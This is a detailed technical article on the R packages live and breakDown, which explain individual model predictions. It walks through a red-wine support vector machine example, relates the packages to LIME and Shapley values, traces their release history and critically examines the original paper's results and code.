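# live and breakDown: two R packages from the MI².AI group for explaining single predictions

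## What the two packages are for and where they came from

live and breakDown are two packages for the statistical programming language R. Each takes a machine-learning model and one of its predictions, and estimates how much each input feature (a patient's age, say, or the alcohol content of a wine) contributed to that prediction. Mateusz Staniak and Przemysław Biecek of the Warsaw University of Technology introduced both in The R Journal: Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, set them beside two better-known methods and ran all four on the same example.

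live simulates cases similar to the one being explained, runs the model on them and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a simple, readable model, usually a linear regression, that approximates the complicated one, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. breakDown starts from the model's average prediction over the data, fixes the features one after another at their values in the case being explained, and records how much the average changes at each step. Both packages are model-agnostic, meaning that they need only the model's predictions and so work with any kind of model.

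### The wine example

Staniak and Biecek took their example from a wine data set that Paulo Cortez and colleagues published in 2009. Each row holds 11 chemical measurements of a red Portuguese Vinho Verde and a quality score. Staniak and Biecek used a support vector machine from the R package e1071 to predict the score from the measurements. They did not tune the model, because its accuracy did not matter for the demonstration. They chose to explain its prediction for the fifth wine in the data.

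| Measurement | Fifth wine |
|---|---|
| Alcohol | 9.4 |
| Chlorides | 0.076 |
| Citric acid | 0 |
| Density | 0.9978 |
| Fixed acidity | 7.4 |
| Free sulfur dioxide | 11 |
| pH | 3.51 |
| Residual sugar | 1.9 |
| Sulphates | 0.56 |
| Total sulfur dioxide | 34 |
| Volatile acidity | 0.7 |

The wine's true quality is 5, and the model predicts 5.032. This close match is weak evidence of accuracy because Staniak and Biecek trained the model on the whole data set, including this wine. The model's average prediction over the data, called the baseline, is 5.613. The prediction for the fifth wine is 0.581 lower, and an explanation has to divide that difference among the 11 measurements.

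With a linear regression the division would be easy. The model would have one coefficient for alcohol, and multiplying it by the distance between this wine's alcohol and the average would give alcohol's share. A support vector machine has no such coefficient. With e1071's default settings, its prediction has the form

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2)$$

where the $x_i$ are wines that the algorithm has kept from the training data, the $a_i$ are their weights, and $b$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Each term depends on how close the new wine lies to a stored one, and all 11 measurements enter that distance together. The effect of a little more alcohol thus depends on the other ten values, which statisticians call an interaction. A random forest is hard to read for a different reason. It averages many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no splits, and although a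 person can follow one small tree, nobody can follow several hundred at once.

Models of this kind are black boxes. Anyone can compute their predictions, but their inner structure, which may have thousands of parameters, is too complex to understand. Staniak and Biecek argue that people will not trust a model they cannot interpret, which is a major obstacle in regulated areas such as personalized medicine.

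A model can have this problem even when it does well on test data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But when they explained a single prediction, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

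### One prediction or the whole model

live and breakDown explain single predictions, whereas many tools for interpreting black boxes describe the model as a whole. Permutation importance, for example, ranks features by how much the model's performance drops when an analyst shuffles the values of one of them, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. A textbook that Biecek later wrote with Tomasz Burzykowski covers both kinds of explanation. Its chapter *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration* discusses which variables are important in a model of heart attack risk, while *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration* discusses how much age, sex and smoking habits each contribute to one patient's score.

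Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature may matter globally but not locally, or the reverse. For example, alcohol might be the strongest predictor of quality across all the wines but explain almost nothing about the prediction for a wine with average alcohol content.

### LIME: a simple model that holds nearby

live is a variant of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in the same paper. LIME rests on the idea that a function too complicated to describe everywhere may still be simple close to one point. It chooses its surrogate by solving

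$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $x$ is the case to explain, and $G$ is a family of readable models, such as all linear ones. The solution $\xi(x)$ is the model in $G$ that minimizes the sum of two penalties.

The first cost, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how badly the surrogate $g$ imitates the black box near $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues simulate cases $z$ around $x$, run the black box on each, and add up the squared errors, weighted by closeness:

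$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

$D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. A simulated case at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of about 0.02, so the same error there counts about a twentieth as much. The surrogate can therefore be badly wrong about distant cases with almost no increase in the weighted error. The symbol $z'$ stands for a simplified description of $z$ in ones and zeros, which for a text might record which words are present. live drops this simplification and fits its surrogate to the original measurements.

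The second term, $\Omega$, penalizes complexity. It may be the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model. In their text experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used a hard limit, with no penalty for up to $K$ words and an infinite penalty beyond that. Without a penalty, a richer family of surrogates could always match the black box at least as well as a simpler one, and the user might end up with a surrogate as hard to understand as the black box.

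Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear surrogate will be faithful to a black box that is highly non-linear even in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the simulated cases and showing it to the user. Choosing how many cases to simulate also takes judgement, and Staniak and Biecek call it an open problem for both LIME and live.

### Shapley values: an average over orders

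The other idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee built a general framework, SHAP, on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the features in a set $S$ take the fifth wine's values and the others vary as they do in the data. With no features fixed, $v$ is 5.613; with all 11 fixed, it is 5.032. If $F$ is the set of all $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

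$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the average prediction from fixing feature $i$ when the features in $S$ are already fixed. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change from fixing feature $i$ over all possible orders.

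A made-up example with two features shows why the order matters. Suppose the average prediction is 5.6. It drops to 5.3 with only alcohol fixed, to 5.5 with only acidity fixed, and to 5.0 with both. If alcohol comes first, it accounts for −0.3 and acidity for the remaining −0.3. If acidity comes first, it accounts for −0.1 and alcohol for −0.5. The Shapley values are the averages, −0.4 for alcohol and −0.2 for acidity, which add up to the full drop of 0.6. In an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate effects for each feature, the order doesn't matter.

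With 11 features there are 39,916,800 orders and 2,048 possible sets $S$, so software often estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders. breakDown instead follows a single order, which it picks step by step, so it doesn't need to average over orders. Lundberg and Lee define $v$ as a conditional expectation, in which the free features vary as they do among cases that share the fixed values. The simpler average used here equals theirs if the features are independent.

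Lundberg and Lee present Shapley values as the only additive attributions with three properties. Under local accuracy, the baseline and the attributions sum to the prediction. Under missingness, an absent feature receives zero. Under consistency, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not fall. Taken literally, these conditions do not quite single out the Shapley values. A rule that fixed alcohol first in every model would also meet them, and in the invented case it would give −0.3 to each feature. A further condition, symmetry, excludes that rule by requiring equal attributions for two features that always add the same amount. Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young that includes symmetry as a condition, but they treat it as redundant. Symmetry matters for breakDown because a single order can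 produce parts that add up to the prediction but cannot treat interacting features alike.

LIME and Shapley values are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's objective yields Shapley values if the penalty $\Omega$ is zero and a simulated case with $k$ of the $p$ features present has the weight

$$\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{k}\,k\,(p-k)}$$

With 11 features, a case that keeps only one feature has the same weight as a case that keeps ten, 1/11, while a case that keeps five has a weight of 1/1386. Closeness to $x$ therefore no longer decides the weight. Using these weights means giving up the penalty, which Staniak and Biecek see as a serious limitation, because without it the explanation will not be sparse, meaning that it will not leave out the minor features.

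### From an internship to The R Journal

The project seems to have begun in the summer of 2017. According to Staniak's *CV*, he interned at the Warsaw University of Technology that July, working on the local interpretability of machine-learning models under Biecek's supervision. In December he spoke at a symposium in Berlin, and the package page, RDocumentation's *live* (2020), lists a 2017 Berlin talk among the conference talks on live.

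breakDown took shape over the same months. Biecek, in *breakDown*, is named as its author and Aleksandra Grudziąż as a contributor, and the earliest tutorials date from 2 December 2017. The change log, R-universe's *NEWS*, shows how narrow the package was at first. Version 0.1 handled linear models and generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. A separate function served random forests from one particular R package, ranger. Biecek prepared version 0.1.3 for CRAN, the central archive of R packages, on 29 January 2018. Version 0.1.4 followed on 27 February with a model-agnostic function, which made the ranger one unnecessary. Only then could breakDown explain a support vector machine like the one in the wine example.

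live probably reached CRAN in early April. ModelOriented's *Releases* page mentions a repair to variable selection in the first CRAN version, and the live change log, R-universe's *NEWS*, has such a repair under version 1.4.2, dated 3 April 2018. Staniak and Biecek's preprint came out the same month. The R Journal received the paper on 1 May and published it on 11 December 2018. The fifth wine and its prediction stayed the same between the two versions, but the authors raised the number of wines that live simulates from 500 to 2,000, and they switched from the R package ShapleyR to another, iml, for the Shapley values.

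Staniak's affiliation also changed, from the University of Wrocław to the Warsaw University of Technology, where Biecek held a post as well as one at the University of Warsaw. The funding changed too, though both grants came from Poland's National Science Centre. The preprint credits a grant for MLGenSig, a project on genetic signatures. The published paper credits grant 2017/27/B/ST6/01307, which supported DALEX, the group's broader toolbox for explaining models.

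live and breakDown came from MI2 Data Lab, which Biecek led and Staniak belonged to from 2016 to 2019. According to *MLGenSig*, an early description by MI², the group consisted mostly of master's and doctoral students. It had already released another explainability tool, *randomForestExplainer* (Paluszynska, Biecek and Jiang, 2020), which shows which variables matter most in a random forest. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates that package's first release to 15 July 2017. It handles only random forests and describes a forest as a whole, so live and breakDown appear to be the group's first tools for explaining single predictions. Biecek still leads the group, now called MI².AI, and its members come mostly from the mathematics and computer science departments of the two Warsaw universities, as he writes in *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*.

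## How live fits a simple model around one prediction

live has one R function for each step: `sample_locally` simulates the wines, `add_predictions` runs the black box, `fit_explanation` fits the surrogate, and `plot` draws it. The first step limits what the later ones can find.

### Simulating wines that differ in one measurement

The default sampler makes $m$ copies of the wine. In each copy it picks one of the 11 measurements at random and replaces its value with that of a randomly chosen wine from the data. One copy might have an alcohol content of 11.2 and otherwise match the original, while another might differ only in pH. Staniak and Biecek set $m$ to 2,000, so each measurement changes in about 182 copies.

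In Staniak and Biecek's preprint, a different feature was changed in each of the first 11 copies, so every feature changed at least once. The published algorithm leaves this to chance, which makes no practical difference with 11 features and 2,000 copies. But with 1,000 features and 500 copies, at least half the features would never change, and `fit_explanation` drops such features before fitting the model.

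Changing only one measurement can also produce impossible wines. Free sulfur dioxide is part of total sulfur dioxide, yet a copy may have 40 units of free sulfur dioxide and a total of 34. The support vector machine still returns a prediction for such a wine, although its training data contained none like it.

After `add_predictions` attaches the model's predictions to the copies, the user can reuse the same copies for other models, so differences between the explanations cannot come from different random draws.

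### Weighting the copies and fitting a line

By default, `fit_explanation` fits a linear regression. In the preprint, every copy had the same weight. Version 1.5.0 introduced weights that depend on distance, according to the change log from ModelOriented, the GitHub organization that hosts the group's packages. On 5 May 2018, four days after The R Journal received the paper, version 1.5.3 made a Gaussian kernel the default function for turning distances into weights.

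The package manual, Staniak and Biecek's *Local Interpretable (Model-Agnostic) Visual Explanations*, describes this kernel as LIME's with $\sigma = 1$. The package also offers the inverse of the Euclidean distance and an "identity" kernel that restores equal weights. Users can also write their own kernel, as CRAN's *live package use case* explains.

live measures distance in standard deviations. Since a default copy differs from the original in one measurement, its distance is simply how far that measurement has moved. A copy whose alcohol has moved by two standard deviations therefore carries very little weight.

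One-at-a-time sampling also makes the regression unusually simple. Let $C_k$ be the copies in which measurement $k$ changed, $u_i$ the size of the change in copy $i$, $w_i$ the copy's weight, and $f(z_i)$ the black box prediction for it. The least-squares slope for measurement $k$ is

$$b_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in C_k} w_i u_i \,\bigl(f(z_i) - a\bigr)}{\sum_{i \in C_k} w_i u_i^2}$$

where $a$ is the surrogate's prediction for the original wine. Only copies with a changed alcohol value enter the sums for alcohol, and the same holds for every other measurement. The surrogate therefore amounts to 11 separate lines, linked only by the shared value $a$. Each line rests on about 182 copies, although the plot of the coefficients prints 2,000 beside every feature.

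### The surrogate for the fifth wine

live draws a linear surrogate in two ways. A forest plot shows the coefficients with confidence intervals and p-values, and a waterfall plot shows how much each measurement contributes to the surrogate's prediction. The table sets the coefficients from the preprint, which used 500 equally weighted copies, beside those from the journal, which used 2,000 copies and the Gaussian kernel. The last column gives the parts in the journal's waterfall plot.

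| Measurement | Coefficient, preprint | Coefficient, journal | Waterfall part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphates | 1.19 | 2.56 | −0.022 |
| Volatile acidity | −1.47 | −1.43 | −0.020 |
| Alcohol | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.019 |
| pH | −0.29 | −0.82 | −0.017 |
| Citric acid | −0.54 | −0.66 | 0.016 |
| Fixed acidity | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.011 |
| Chlorides | 1.12 | −2.57 | 0.004 |
| Density | −27.45 | −25.69 | −0.003 |
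| Free sulfur dioxide | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.001 |
| Total sulfur dioxide | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.001 |
| Residual sugar | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

Each coefficient depends on the unit of its measurement, so the coefficients can't be used to rank the measurements by importance. Density has by far the largest coefficient, but density hardly varies between wines, and a rise of 0.001 lowers the surrogate's prediction by only 0.026. According to the manual, the `standardize` option of `fit_explanation` rescales every numerical feature to mean 0 and variance 1. The code only subtracts the mean, so the coefficients still depend on the units.

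The waterfall plot puts the measurements on a common scale. Each variable's contribution is its coefficient times the distance between this wine's value and an average. The contributions add up to −0.073, but the prediction is 0.581 below the baseline. Most of the discrepancy comes from the choice of average. live uses the average over the simulated copies, and ten out of eleven copies still have the wine's own alcohol content. Their average alcohol is therefore about a tenth of a point above the wine's 9.4, while the average in the real data is about one point above it.

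Each part is thus about one eleventh of what it would be if live counted from the average wine. Multiplying the total by 11 gives roughly −0.80, which overshoots the true gap of −0.581. Some overshoot is expected because live fits the lines near one wine, and this calculation extends them to the whole data set. The plot is still useful for comparing measurements. Sulphates, volatile acidity, alcohol and pH all pull the prediction down by almost the same amount, and citric acid pushes it up by a similar amount.

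### Can the tree reveal interactions?

A linear surrogate cannot represent an interaction, so Staniak and Biecek recommend decision trees as an alternative that "can help discover interactions". They fitted a tree with up to two levels of splits to the same 2,000 copies. They had to weight the copies equally because the tree software accepts only whole-number weights.

The tree first splits the copies on alcohol, at 10.6. It splits those above 10.6 on alcohol again, at 11.6, with 44 copies below that value and 25 above. It splits the rest on volatile acidity, with 94 copies at or below 0.54 and 1,837 above. A reader could easily take this for an interaction in which volatile acidity matters only when alcohol is low.

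The sampler would produce this pattern even if the black box had no interactions. The fifth wine has an alcohol content of 9.4, so the sampler must have changed the alcohol in every copy above 10.6. The 69 copies on that side of the tree all keep the original volatile acidity of 0.7, so no algorithm could split them by acidity. We therefore cannot tell from this sample whether lower acidity would help a stronger wine.

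This can hide an interaction completely. Suppose a model consists only of an interaction between two features, predicting a quality of 6 for wines with more than 10.6 alcohol and at most 0.54 volatile acidity, and 5 for all others. The fifth wine fails both conditions, so changing one feature cannot raise its prediction. All 2,000 copies get a 5, and `fit_explanation` stops with the error message that all predicted values were equal.

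The claim about trees is therefore wrong for the default sampler. Unlike a straight line, a tree can still show the thresholds at which the prediction changes as one measurement varies.

### P-values from simulated wines

In the journal's forest plot, ten of the 11 measurements have p-values below 0.001, and residual sugar has a p-value of 0.9. These values depend on how many copies the user asks for, so a small one isn't necessarily strong evidence.

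In an ordinary regression, a p-value helps separate a real relationship from noise in a limited sample. The support vector machine has no such noise, since it always returns the same prediction for the same wine. The regression's errors arise where the model's curve departs from a straight line. With everything else unchanged, four times as many copies would make the confidence intervals about half as wide, and enough copies would push the p-value of any nonzero slope below any threshold. White, Rassweiler and colleagues object to p-values in ecological simulations for the same reason and advise researchers to look at effect sizes (*Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*).

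The p-value for total sulfur dioxide fell from 0.417 in the preprint to below 0.001 in the journal version, but the coefficient rounds to 0.00 in both, and its contribution in the waterfall plot is a negligible −0.001. The drop in p-value can't be attributed to the larger sample alone, because the kernel also changed.

The intervals indicate roughly how far a coefficient would move if the user drew new copies with the same settings. Staniak and Biecek report that in their experience the results are stable, which is consistent with the narrow intervals. But the intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the settings themselves. For the same support vector machine and the same wine, the chlorides interval runs from 0.32 to 1.91 in the preprint and from −2.71 to −2.43 in the journal version, so the coefficient changes sign. The two versions' intervals for sulphates and pH do not overlap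 either.

The change of kernel is the most likely cause. In the formula for $b_k$, each copy contributes to the denominator in proportion to $w_i u_i^2$. A copy three standard deviations away contributes nine times as much as a copy one standard deviation away when the weights are equal, but only about 1/330 as much with the Gaussian kernel. The preprint's coefficients therefore describe a trend across the whole range of each measurement, while the journal's describe the slope near the fifth wine.

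*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes a similar effect in LIME. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, LIME found locally important features more reliably when it sampled close to the case, and tended to find globally important ones when it sampled more widely. A user of live who wants to know whether chlorides raise or lower the prediction should therefore try several kernels before trusting the sign.

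### The same wine in lime

The R package lime instead cuts each measurement into four bins at the quartiles of the data and records only whether a simulated wine falls in the same bin as the original. For the fifth wine, the alcohol feature becomes "alcohol <= 9.5", which is either true or false. Raising the alcohol from 9.4 to 9.5 doesn't change this feature, while it adds 0.02 to the prediction of live's surrogate. However, a true-or-false feature can capture that wines in a middle bin score higher than wines on either side, which a single slope cannot. Staniak and Biecek argue that working with the original measurements makes more effective use of the data.

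The paper's run of lime is a poor basis for comparing lime with live. It had an explanation fit of 0.12, so lime's surrogate accounted for only 12% of the variation in the black box predictions. A fit this low suggests that the bars in the plot describe the model badly. The paper gives no such figure for live. Even a high fit would be little evidence that live's surrogate matches the model for wines that differ from the original in two or more measurements, because live's sample has none.

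The plot also lists "quality <= 5" among the 11 features, although quality is the support vector machine's output, not one of its inputs. Any weight lime gave it came from chance in the sampling. Staniak and Biecek had passed lime all 12 columns of the row and asked for 11 features, and lime left out fixed acidity, a real input.

The printed code also doesn't match the plot. It builds the explainer with `lime(wine[5, ], wine_svm_model)`, which computes the bins from the fifth wine alone. With one wine, each variable's quartiles are all equal, but the plot shows bins such as 22 to 38 for total sulfur dioxide and 0.55 to 0.62 for sulphates, which can only come from many wines. Staniak and Biecek presumably used the full data set for the plot and printed a different line of code.

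### Other samplers, and a successor

live has two more samplers, which R Documentation's *Generate dataset for local exploration* lists as "permute" and "normal". Both change several features at once, so either could in principle expose an interaction.

The source code in *sampling methods* shows that "permute" redraws every measurement independently from the data. The simulated wines therefore do not depend on the fifth wine unless the user holds some measurements fixed. Only the kernel can then make the surrogate local, but it gives most of the simulated wines very little weight. If all 11 measurements move by one standard deviation, the Gaussian weight is $e^{-11}$, or about 0.00002. A tree fitted with equal weights would not be local, and it would be the same for every wine apart from random variation.

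With "normal", live draws the numerical features from a multivariate normal distribution whose mean and covariances the user supplies. A user could centre it on the fifth wine and keep the spread small to get nearby wines that differ in many measurements. This method suits a tree best, since the sample is local without weights. But the fifth wine has no citric acid, so a distribution centred on it would give half the copies a negative amount.

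RDocumentation dates the last CRAN version of live, 1.5.13, to 15 January 2020. *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) reports 18,009 CRAN downloads for live and 110,090 for lime by March 2021.

Staniak and Biecek had meanwhile written another package, localModel, which its RDocumentation page calls the successor to live. localModel returns to yes-or-no features but uses the black box's predictions to choose where to cut. ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* describes how this works for a numerical feature. localModel varies the feature's value while holding the rest of the case constant and records the predictions, which form a curve called a ceteris paribus profile. A small decision tree then divides the curve into intervals. The new feature is 1 if a value lies in the same interval as the original value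 and 0 otherwise.

To simulate a case, localModel sets a random number of these features to 0. It then converts the ones and zeros back into ordinary values by drawing from the matching part of the data, and runs the black box on them. The surrogate is a LASSO regression, a linear model with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. This kind of variable selection was optional in live.

R4DS's *Code Examples in R* applies lime and localModel to a random forest's prediction of survival for an eight-year-old boy in first class on the Titanic. lime splits age at 22, a quartile of the passengers' ages, and localModel splits it at 15.36, where the forest's predictions for this boy change. Being in the younger group adds 0.173 to the predicted chance of survival in lime's surrogate and 0.120 in localModel's. The forest predicts a 42% chance of survival for the boy, while the surrogates predict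 48 or 49%.

localModel switches several features in the same copy, so its sample contains the combinations that live's default sampler never produces. Its surrogate is still a sum of separate effects, so an interaction can change the coefficients but has no term of its own. Biecek and Staniak (2021) released version 0.5 of *localModel* on 14 September 2021.

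## How breakDown splits a prediction into parts

breakDown fits no surrogate. Its main function, `broken`, computes the parts of a prediction from the model itself, with a short formula for linear models and a search for all others.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds the products to an intercept. The obvious way to divide its prediction for a case $x^*$ would be to give feature $i$ the product $x^*_i\beta_i$. Staniak and Biecek first subtract the feature's mean over the data, $\bar{x}_i$, so the part becomes

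$$(x^*_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\beta_i$$

For a wine with average alcohol content, the part for alcohol is zero. The parts add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

Centring helps because the zero point of a scale is often arbitrary. The linear surrogate that live fitted for the fifth wine has a density coefficient of −25.69. Multiplied by the wine's density of 0.9978, this gives −25.63, which makes little sense as a share of a quality score of about 5. If the laboratory had recorded density minus 1, roughly the difference from water, the wine's value would be −0.0022 and the product +0.06. The predictions would be the same, since only the intercept changes, but density would now seem to raise the quality. The centred part is identical on both scales because the value and the mean shift together. Changing the unit makes no difference with or without centring, since the coefficient changes in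 inverse proportion.

The package's GitHub front page, *Break Down*, gives an example with a linear regression for white wines. The baseline is 5.9 and the prediction for the first wine is 5.6. This wine is very sweet, and its residual sugar adds 1.2. Its density subtracts 1.0, its alcohol 0.33 and its pH 0.13. The other seven measurements each change the prediction by at most 0.04.

For a generalized linear model, the formula applies on the scale where the model is a sum. In logistic regression, for example, the parts add up to the log-odds of the outcome, not its probability.

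### Fixing features in a black box

For a black box, breakDown uses $v(S)$, the average prediction with the features in $S$ fixed at the fifth wine's values. To estimate it, the package copies those values into every row of the data, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on all $n$ altered rows and averages the results:

$$\hat{v}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x^*_S,\; x^{(i)}_{-S}\bigr)$$

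Here $x^{(i)}_{-S}$ stands for row $i$'s own values of the features outside $S$. The contribution of feature $j$ is the change in this average when $j$ joins the set:

$$\hat{v}(S \cup \{j\}) - \hat{v}(S)$$

For example, setting alcohol to 9.4 in every wine lowers the average prediction from 5.613 to 5.295, so alcohol contributes −0.318 if breakDown fixes it first. Staniak and Biecek acknowledge that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko measured contributions in a similar way in 2008.

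In the original definition, the formula fixes the features in the set, but the explanation below it describes those features as varying and the others as fixed. The formula is right, because the paper also states that putting all the features in the set gives the prediction itself.

The order does not matter in an additive model, $f(x) = \sum_k g_k(x_k)$, because fixing feature $j$ only replaces the average of $g_j$ with $g_j(x^*_j)$. If $g_j$ is a straight line, the centred formula above gives the change. For a non-additive model, the package has to choose an order.

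### The step-up and step-down searches

breakDown chooses its order greedily, which means that it takes the best option at each step without considering later ones. It offers two searches, step-up and step-down. (The PDF of the paper numbers them Algorithms 4 and 3, while Staniak and Biecek's web version has them as 3 and 2.)

Step-up, the default, starts with nothing fixed. It tries fixing each of the 11 measurements in turn and keeps the one that moves the average prediction farthest from the baseline. It then tries each of the remaining ten along with the one already fixed, and continues until all 11 are fixed.

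Step-down starts from the original prediction, with all 11 measurements fixed. At each step, it frees the measurement that leaves the average prediction closest to the original. Once all are free, the package reverses the list so that the plot again runs from the baseline to the prediction.

The table shows the step-up search for the wine example. The last two columns give the step-down result and each measurement's place in the step-down plot.

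| Measurement | Step-up part | Average after this step | Step-down part | Place in step-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 5.613 | | |
| Alcohol | −0.318 | 5.295 | −0.318 | 1 |
| Volatile acidity | −0.193 | 5.102 | −0.193 | 2 |
| Sulphates | −0.068 | 5.034 | −0.068 | 3 |
| pH | −0.083 | 4.951 | −0.058 | 6 |
| Residual sugar | −0.035 | 4.916 | −0.011 | 9 |
| Density | −0.031 | 4.885 | −0.035 | 7 |
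| Chlorides | −0.021 | 4.864 | −0.010 | 10 |
| Total sulfur dioxide | −0.003 | 4.861 | −0.007 | 11 |
| Free sulfur dioxide | 0.004 | 4.865 | 0.063 | 8 |
| Fixed acidity | 0.024 | 4.889 | −0.007 | 4 |
| Citric acid | 0.144 | 5.032 | 0.063 | 5 |

After three steps the average is 5.034, almost exactly the final prediction. The next five measurements lower it by another 0.173, and the last three bring it back up.

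Citric acid comes last although its part is the third largest. At each step, the step-up rule picks the measurement that leaves the average farthest from the baseline, and after the first step the average is below the baseline. A measurement that raises the average brings it closer to the baseline, so step-up leaves it until the end, however large its effect. The bars of a step-up plot therefore run roughly from most negative to most positive, and their order is a poor guide to importance.

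Opposite changes can cancel out in the average, so a measurement's part is zero if fixing it raises the prediction for half the wines and lowers it equally for the rest. Since version 0.1.6, which R-universe dates to 14 June 2018, breakDown has had an option, `keep_distributions`, that stores the individual predictions at every step so that the plot can show how each row's prediction changes.

In the printed step-up search, the comment specifies a large distance from the baseline, but the formula beneath it measures distance from the final prediction. The paper's output shows that the formula is wrong. One of its twelve rows, "quality = 5", has a contribution of 0.000. Quality is what the model predicts, so fixing it changes nothing and leaves the average 0.581 away from the final prediction. Fixing alcohol leaves the average only 0.263 away, so the printed formula would have put quality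 before alcohol. Quality comes ninth, between the measurements that lower the average and those that raise it, as the baseline rule would place it. The package source, *Model Agnostic Approach to Breaking Down of Model Predictions*, confirms that the code measures distance from the baseline.

The quality row should not be there, since the journal's code removes that column before calling `broken`. The preprint's code keeps the column, but the output is the same in both versions, so Staniak and Biecek probably updated the code and kept the old output. The row doesn't distort the other parts. The paper also captions its step-by-step plot as step-down, although the numbers are from step-up.

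### How much the order matters

Staniak and Biecek describe the results of the two searches as "very similar". That holds for alcohol, volatile acidity and sulphates, but these results had to agree because both plots fix these three measurements in the same order, so breakDown computes the same three differences twice.

The agreement is weaker among the other eight. Citric acid contributes 0.144 in one plot and 0.063 in the other, and free sulfur dioxide goes from 0.004 to 0.063. Fixed acidity changes sign, from 0.024 to −0.007. These contributions are small next to alcohol's −0.318, but the plots differ on which variables raise the prediction and by how much.

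Citric acid's part differs between the two plots because it depends on which measurements are already fixed. In the step-up plot, citric acid is added to the ten other measurements, and in the step-down plot to only four. The step-up results alone also reveal an interaction. At the third step, the search selected sulphates over pH, so pH could have lowered the average by at most 0.068. One step later, pH lowered it by 0.083, so fixing sulphates must have strengthened the effect of pH.

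For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction for the point (1, 1) is 1. The baseline is 0.25, since only one of the four equally likely combinations gives a 1.

| Order | Part of $x_1$ | Part of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $x_2$ first | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

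Fixing one feature at 1 raises the average prediction from 0.25 to 0.5, and then fixing the other at 1 raises it to 1. Each feature adds 0.25 by itself. The remaining 0.25 arises only because both are 1, and a single order assigns all of it to the feature fixed last.

Both features move the average equally far, so the greedy rule doesn't determine which comes first. The code breaks the tie by taking the feature whose column comes first in the data. If that is $x_1$, step-up fixes it first and gives it 0.25, while step-down releases it first and gives it 0.50. Swapping the two columns would reverse both results without changing the model or the data in any way that matters.

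Interactions can also reverse the direction of an effect. The textbook chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)* uses survival figures for men and boys on the Titanic. In these figures, being in second class lowers a boy's chance of survival by 7 percentage points if class is considered before age, but raises it by 51 points if considered after.

### Which average does breakDown compute?

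Like Lundberg and Lee, Staniak and Biecek define $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, $E[f(x) \mid x_S = x^*_S]$, the average prediction among wines that already have the fixed values. Their estimator instead writes those values into all the wines and averages the predictions, a method known as marginal averaging. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the two averages agree only when the features are independent, although they can also agree for some models, such as one that uses none of the related features.

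The definition and breakDown's calculation can assign the whole contribution to different variables. Suppose the model is still $f = x_1 x_2$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The baseline is now 0.5. Every case with $x_1 = 1$ has a prediction of 1, so under the definition $x_1$ contributes 0.5 when it comes first, and $x_2$ adds nothing. breakDown would set $x_1$ to 1 in every row and leave $x_2$ unchanged. Half the rows would become (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data, and the average would stay at 0.5. In the same order, breakDown would therefore attribute nothing to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$.

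In the wine example, breakDown's search fixes total sulfur dioxide at 34 before it fixes free sulfur dioxide. Like live's sampler, it therefore creates impossible wines that have more free sulfur dioxide than total sulfur dioxide.

Still, a good argument for marginal averaging is that it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared both kinds of average in Shapley values for linear models. Marginal averaging gives $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\beta_i$, the same formula as breakDown's. Conditional averaging shares the credit among correlated features and can give some to a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional averaging gave part of the credit to body mass index, which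 wasn't in the model.

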